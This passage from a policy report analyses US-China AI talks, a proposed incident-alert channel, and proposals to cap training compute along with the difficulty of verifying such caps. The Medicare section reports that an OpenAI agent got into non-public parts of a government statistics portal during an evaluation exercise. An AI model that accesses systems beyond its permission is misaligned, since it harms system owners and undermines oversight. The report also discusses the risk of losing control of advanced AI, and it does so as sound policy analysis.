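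Official statements are friendlier but attach conditions. On September 28, 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep up the AI dialogue. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo described the dialogue as integral to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity," and said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI. An American official might want an AI channel to keep working however bad relations become, but Beijing has a reason to stop answering when relations sour if it sees the channel as part of good relations.

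Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), disagrees. Sun told Lim and Kok that an AI alert system would not require the two sides to build strategic trust first, because it starts by acknowledging shared vulnerabilities. Sun wants designated contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures, so that both governments can clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. A commentary on the CISS website also urges both governments to move quickly. Chen, however, expects real substance only after the two sides have built mutual trust.

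Some evidence supports Sun. Elmgren and Koh note that China's 2025 national emergency plan put AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and that Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control." The American government tightened its own oversight after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. Both governments therefore seem to fear some of the same events. But they also shared a danger in 2001, and the phone still went unanswered. Sun's argument is most convincing for events that threaten both countries, such as criminals stealing a powerful model. It is less convincing when one country's system harms the other, because one government then has to explain itself to another that has a grievance.

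### The IAPS proposal and its maritime model

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (September 2026), Sarah Godek and Elmgren answer the objection by proposing a standing forum with four functions. Elmgren's earlier draft with Koh gives many of the details.

The forum would first develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and so endangers life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. They suggest adapting existing reporting templates, including one from the OECD.

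A second function is the routine exchange of information about risks, incidents and each country's domestic rules. This is partly for practice, since officials who talk every month know whom to call. Regular contact also makes a sudden silence informative. The best precedent is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which still pass notices between Washington and Moscow.

The forum would also set procedures for each government to notify the other of an incident. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models. The foreign ministry could run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. Notices would be voluntary and contain only technical facts. The channel would not address who was responsible for an incident, and the governments would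 handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels.

Finally, the two sides would meet after an incident to review it, much as the American and Soviet navies did every year under the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

Godek and Elmgren take the format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the American and Chinese defense ministries signed in January 1998. The agreement set up regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air, but the two militaries did not add rules of conduct until their 2014 memorandum. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if its meetings are regular, its scope is narrow and both sides see value in it.

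The record of the maritime agreement supports part of that. It has lasted more than 25 years, and it gave officers a place to discuss the EP-3 collision, at a special meeting in September 2001, five months afterward. But the agreement was already three years old when the planes collided, and still no one answered the phone. Despite their narrow, technical agenda, the agreement's meetings were also among those China cancelled over Pelosi's visit, and they did not resume until April 2024. The American navy, by contrast, went ahead with its 1980 review with the Soviets despite the invasion of Afghanistan. The precedent is therefore fairly good evidence that the two militaries can review an incident afterward, but it gives little reason to think they can manage one while it is happening.

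As a partial remedy, Elmgren and Koh wanted civilian agencies to host the AI channel, because military contacts are especially likely to be disrupted by politics. The September proposal has civilian and military subgroups, with technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. It assigns military AI in the physical world to existing defense channels, including the maritime agreement and the Defense Telephone Link. The two governments would therefore handle a collision between two drone ships through the same channels that China shut or ignored in 2022 and 2023.

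Staffing a crisis channel would also be difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institutional setup that combines model testing, national security authority and diplomatic coordination. An alert could reach a diplomat who cannot judge it or an engineer who cannot act on it.

### What the two governments have agreed

None of the official steps on AI so far limits what either country may build or own. Most only set up further talks.

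| Date | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI | Talks |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Talks |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear use | Risk reduction, by declaration |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss a government dialogue on AI | Talks |
| September 2026 | The two governments create a dialogue and agree to set up an incident channel | Talks, plus a risk reduction measure still to be built |
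| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to keep humans in military decisions, by the American account | Risk reduction, by declaration |

The delegations at the Geneva meeting of May 14, 2024, were mismatched, and the meeting produced no agreement. The United States complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and China complained about export restrictions on computer hardware.

The statement on nuclear weapons came six months later. In it, each country renounced the option of letting a machine decide to launch, a commitment the United States had already made on its own and was urging China and Russia to match. The statement counts as risk reduction because the two countries gave up this option but no weapons or computers. Neither can check whether the other has kept its word, and the statement sets out no procedure for telling the other side that an automated system has malfunctioned.

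After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, with discussions likely to start within four to eight weeks. China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session took place in New York in September, as part of the regular trade consultations between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. This arrangement gives AI a place in meetings that both leaders care about, but it also exposes the talks to disputes over tariffs.

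At the end of Xi's state visit that month, each government published its own list of outcomes. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives Beijing's list, with AI seventh of eight items. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American list.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
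| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two governments' accounts are almost identical in substance, so they did agree on something, but the difference in terms could matter. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," yet the phrase does not appear in the Chinese text. If the term means all AI, as the Trump administration uses it, the difference doesn't matter. But researchers commonly use it for systems far more capable than people, and under that definition the channel would not cover an ordinary chatbot that misread a cargo manifest. According to the Chinese text, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible."

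*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump wrote on the day of the talks that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is." Trump added that this was China's position too, although Xi said hours later that AI must always remain under human control. The channel may have survived the summit because it restricts nobody and is therefore compatible with both statements.

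Bessent gave more detail in a November 10 speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public document named the channel's staff, defined a reportable incident or explained what either side should do after an alert. Neither government had published a response time or a date for the November exchange.

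It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, and the governments may count that conversation. Bessent gave the main result on CNBC the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed to keep humans in military decisions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says both that humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" may start without a human. The first version would rule out a drone that fires on its own, while the second would allow it once a commander had approved the operation. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, so there is no text to show which version the leaders intended.

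### The Medicare breach as a test

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that it had no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to a November article in Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

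Suppose the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry. The two governments would first have to decide whether such a breach warrants an alert. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition it probably would not, because it endangered no lives and required no large-scale response, but Beijing would surely want to know anyway. A lower threshold would cover cases like this one, but also many trivial ones, and officials who receive notices every day may stop reading them carefully.

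The response time also depends on when the clock starts, which could be when the agent breaks in, when the company notices or when the company tells Washington. In the Cold War each government held the weapons whose accidents it promised to report, but private companies run the most advanced AI models, so a government may not know about an incident until a company reports it. A one-hour response time between capitals would help little if the company took three months to report. Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, though they would build the channel without waiting for it to improve. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, also sees the absence of the private sector as a gap in the official plan.

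The message would be awkward to write. China would first ask whether an American agency had ordered the intrusion, but Elmgren and Koh want to keep questions of attribution out of the channel. They also want clearly hostile acts handled elsewhere, yet an American model inside a Chinese government network would look hostile until someone explained it. The channel would have to carry at least a statement that no official had ordered the breach. Beijing could not verify that statement, but would have more reason to believe it if it arrived before China's own security staff found the breach.

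A later review would need the agent's logs, which record its actions and instructions. OpenAI would hold the logs, and they might reveal how the company trains its models. Washington would have to decide how much a Chinese official could see.

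## The case for limits on AI capability, and whether it can wait

Washington would hesitate to show a Chinese official the logs from a single incident. A limit on AI capability would require both governments to disclose much more, including where their data centers are and what runs in them. Supporters of such limits think the danger of advanced AI justifies that disclosure.

### What a cap would count

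The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The main limit is on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model:

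| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The last rule is there because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so no government can recall them, but governments can try to limit how much people improve them.

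Enforcement depends on tracking chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center. If a country broke the rules and sanctions failed, others could sabotage its data centers or, as a last resort, bomb them.

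Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, but they sketch a hypothetical path toward it that begins with confidence-building. The two presidents would first declare that neither country will be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Secure communication channels, yearly confidential disclosures about powerful systems and data centers, and advance notice of large training runs would follow. Caps would appear only in the third stage. The draft's steps for today include AI hotlines, so Scher and colleagues differ from the CNAS and Brookings authors mainly on the final goal.

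### One model, six years

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 6.3 times the proposed cap and 630 times the level at which monitoring would begin. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, would also have been illegal. To stay within the cap with 70 billion parameters, a developer would have to stop training at about 2.4 trillion tokens.

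But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, the cost of matching the 70-billion-parameter model would fall as follows:

| Years later | Compute for the same capability | Status under a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 1 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
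| 2 | 7.0 × 10²³ | Allowed with approval |
| 6 | 8.6 × 10²¹ | Allowed without approval |

The model would fall below the cap after about 20 months. To hold capability constant, the coalition would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink just as fast, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years.

The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. This part is the hardest to check because inspectors have nothing to count. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and their job would be easier because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. One leak could matter a great deal. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor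 of 7.2 on its own.

### Why risk reduction might not be enough

Supporters of a cap on training compute are worried about dangers other than accidents like a collision between two drone ships, which a cap would not prevent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: a country that races may lose, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of the systems they build. Fear of falling behind gives each side a reason to cut safety work, and a hotline would not change that. It would let one government tell the other that a company had lost control of a model, but this would help only if the model were weak enough to contain.

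The strength of this argument depends on how likely a loss of control is, and experts disagree widely about that. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from AI that outperforms people. That is a large minority for so serious a risk, but the researchers were giving opinions about systems that nobody has built.

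The argument also assumes a race, but Rendall and colleagues do not think China has yet set out to reach superintelligence first. Chan (2026), the Brookings researcher who proposed an AI hotline, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy, not to build human-level general intelligence. If that is right, the United States could slow down somewhat on its own without losing a race. Now would also be a good time to seek a cap, since governments can more easily renounce a goal they have not yet adopted.

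Waiting also makes limits harder to verify. The draft limits the training of new models but lets people keep running existing ones. Scher and colleagues thought this safe in August 2025 because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Once models can, inspectors must also monitor what the models are doing. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues saw the work of AI coding agents as arguably an early stage of AI speeding up its own development.

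### Are caps out of reach?

In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries and wrote that only money and physical constraints restrained either side (Ferguson 2026). The usual reply to the case for caps is that this will not change soon. Four arguments of unequal strength support this reply.

**Verification can expose secrets.** In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that checking compliance may also reveal weaknesses the other side could exploit in a war. Each side needs such checks to trust a limit. If no arrangement can show compliance without revealing too much, rivals reach no agreement even if both would prefer one.

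Software makes verification even harder, because a country can change a weapon's program after the inspectors leave, so a single visit proves little. Nuclear inspectors had physical tests, but no comparable test shows what a neural network will do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

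Counting chips avoids some of this, because a country can't download more chips after an inspector leaves. But the draft also demands all the code and supervised access to all the data for any run above 10²² FLOP, which would show a rival how a company builds its models. It also concentrates chips in known places, which would give a rival's military a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that others could then disable the chips more easily. Coe and Vaynman's objection is therefore strong against this draft, but weaker against a simple count of chips.

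Secrecy also helps a cheater. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals and concluded that efforts to find hidden chips would fail before efforts to monitor known chips or track new ones. Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Yet by the draft's own figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. The research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, had located the facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Intelligence agencies can surely do better, but they would have to find sites much smaller than satellites can reliably detect.

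**Private companies build AI.** Governments built nuclear weapons themselves, so they could promise to stop. A cap on AI would have to bind companies, but governments have often restricted private industry to keep a treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies obey the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that two federal inspectors work at every commercial nuclear plant. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes how most American firms responded to tariffs and export controls by rerouting their business instead of leaving China. A cap is still possible, but this is a reason to expect evasion, which would make it more expensive to enforce.

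**AI has civilian uses.** Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and consider a ban on all military AI unworkable. A training cap is much narrower. Hospitals and banks could keep using existing models, and the draft allows exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But society would lose whatever good the forbidden models might have done, which could be a great deal.

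**China will not accept limits while it is behind.** Kimmel thinks Beijing may see a cap as a covert way to contain its rise, and notes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position. This is the most serious political obstacle. It might disappear if China caught up, but an agreement between equals would be harder to keep.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which both countries keep installing chips. As the chips accumulate, a country that secretly resumes development can advance faster, so the other has less time to notice and respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. In Gan's main example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling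 it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

Gan considers a follower that is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. With as much compute as the leader, the follower would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These numbers are illustrative because they rest on assumed payoffs and growth rates. They also include only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets it exposes, so the real limits may be tighter. In Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the two countries pause from 2035 to 2040. By Gan's figures, a pause that long would last only if monitoring took far fewer resources or the countries did substantial joint safety work.

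### McGuire, R Street, and Kissinger and Allison

If China will not accept limits now, the United States could try to change its mind by widening the American lead in AI. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, supports a dialogue confined to AI safety but expects little from it while Beijing believes it can catch up. McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind and would widen the gap to 18 or 24 months by closing loopholes in American export controls, such as smuggling and renting chips through the cloud. China might then be frightened enough to accept limits in return for modest constraints on American AI. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also wants export controls to protect the American lead in compute, but its reason is that democracies should set the rules.

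McGuire's plan has two weaknesses. China was far behind the United States in nuclear weapons for decades and responded by building more of them. The plan could also make an agreement harder to verify. Chip tracking works because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Lamberth and Scharre warn that export controls give companies a reason to design equipment without American technology, and give China a reason to build its own supply chain. A cap signed after ten years of tight controls might have to cover a Chinese chip industry that nobody outside China can track.

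The free-market R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues instead that Washington should talk and set up crisis channels but accept no enforceable limits. It cites two treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships, but Japan left the treaty system in 1934, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous weapons program. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, likewise expects AI rules to bind the United States more than China, which it accuses of taking the benefits of trade agreements while blocking their enforcement.

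These cases do not show that every limit fails. The biological convention had no inspections, and the naval treaty led its members to scrap dozens of large ships. The R Street Institute's stronger objection is that AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage. The closest measure is training compute, which inspectors could count, but the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year.

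Henry Kissinger negotiated SALT I, and Graham Allison wrote a standard history of the Cuban missile crisis. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), they urged the American and Chinese presidents to begin arms control talks at once, but they rejected proposals to pause or abolish AI. Those proposals reminded them of the failed American plan of 1946 to put all nuclear weapons under an international authority. No great power, they wrote, had ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

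They proposed modest first steps. Each president would privately explain how he saw the risks and what his country was doing about them, and a group of scientists from both countries would advise them. An international agency would come later. Despite the paper's title, they proposed to begin with what this report calls confidence-building. But they wanted to move faster than most authors who recommend it, because they thought AI was advancing too fast for decades of negotiation and wanted restraints in place before each country's security came to depend on AI.

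### Does risk reduction lead to limits?

The R Street Institute fears that talks on risk reduction will drift into binding limits, and many supporters of risk reduction hope they will. Both assume that risk reduction leads to limits. It could, by building trust, or institutions and a shared vocabulary. But it could also make limits less likely by giving governments something else to sign.

The evidence that hotlines build enough trust to lead to arms limits is weak. The partial test ban came two months after the 1963 hotline, but McGuire attributes both to the Cuban missile crisis, and a new telegraph line could hardly have changed anyone's mind that quickly. No weapons limit has followed the US–China channels of 1998, though a hotline that both sides answered might do more for trust.

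McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, suggests a more deliberate method, graduated reciprocation, in which one power takes a small voluntary step and keeps pressing the others to match it. McNamara thinks the European Union is the most likely to start. But the EU is behind in AI, so Washington and Beijing would lose nothing from its restraint and would have little to match.

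The case for institutions and shared terms is better. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control agreements build on earlier ones, and recommend starting with "low-hanging fruit" such as rules for autonomous ships. Their examples do not quite support this, because in each one a restriction on weapons led to another. Old prohibitions on poison helped lead to the ban on chemical weapons, and the ban on land mines helped lead to the ban on cluster munitions. The Cold War risk reduction centers are more relevant evidence. The two governments were already negotiating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, so the centers did not produce it, but they made it easier to run by carrying its notices.

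How much a measure contributes to a later cap therefore depends on what it requires officials to do. Advance notice of large training runs would require the two governments to agree on how to count compute, where to set a threshold and which office receives the notice. A cap would require the same agreements. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 requires none of them, because an alert about a malfunctioning agent doesn't reveal how much compute anyone has. The channel could work well for ten years without making the two governments any better prepared to verify a cap.

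Talks may also take the place of limits, though history gives this idea little support. Kimmel notes that both governments may want to talk and do nothing, whether to look responsible, to add to a summit's list of results or to stall binding rules. MacCarthy and Schonander say their proposed exchange is "not a negotiation at all." But the hotline did not prevent the test ban, and the naval agreement did not prevent SALT I. Talks can also displace only a limit that is within reach, and China has so far shown no interest in one.

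Delay would matter more if that changed. If efficiency triples each year, a training run that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 370 in three years. Satellites can find the larger cluster. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could reliably find 1,000 chips, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Three years of talks about incidents alone could use up much of the time in which inspectors can still check a cap. If the talks also produced notices of training runs and a register of large data centers, inspectors would have somewhere to start.
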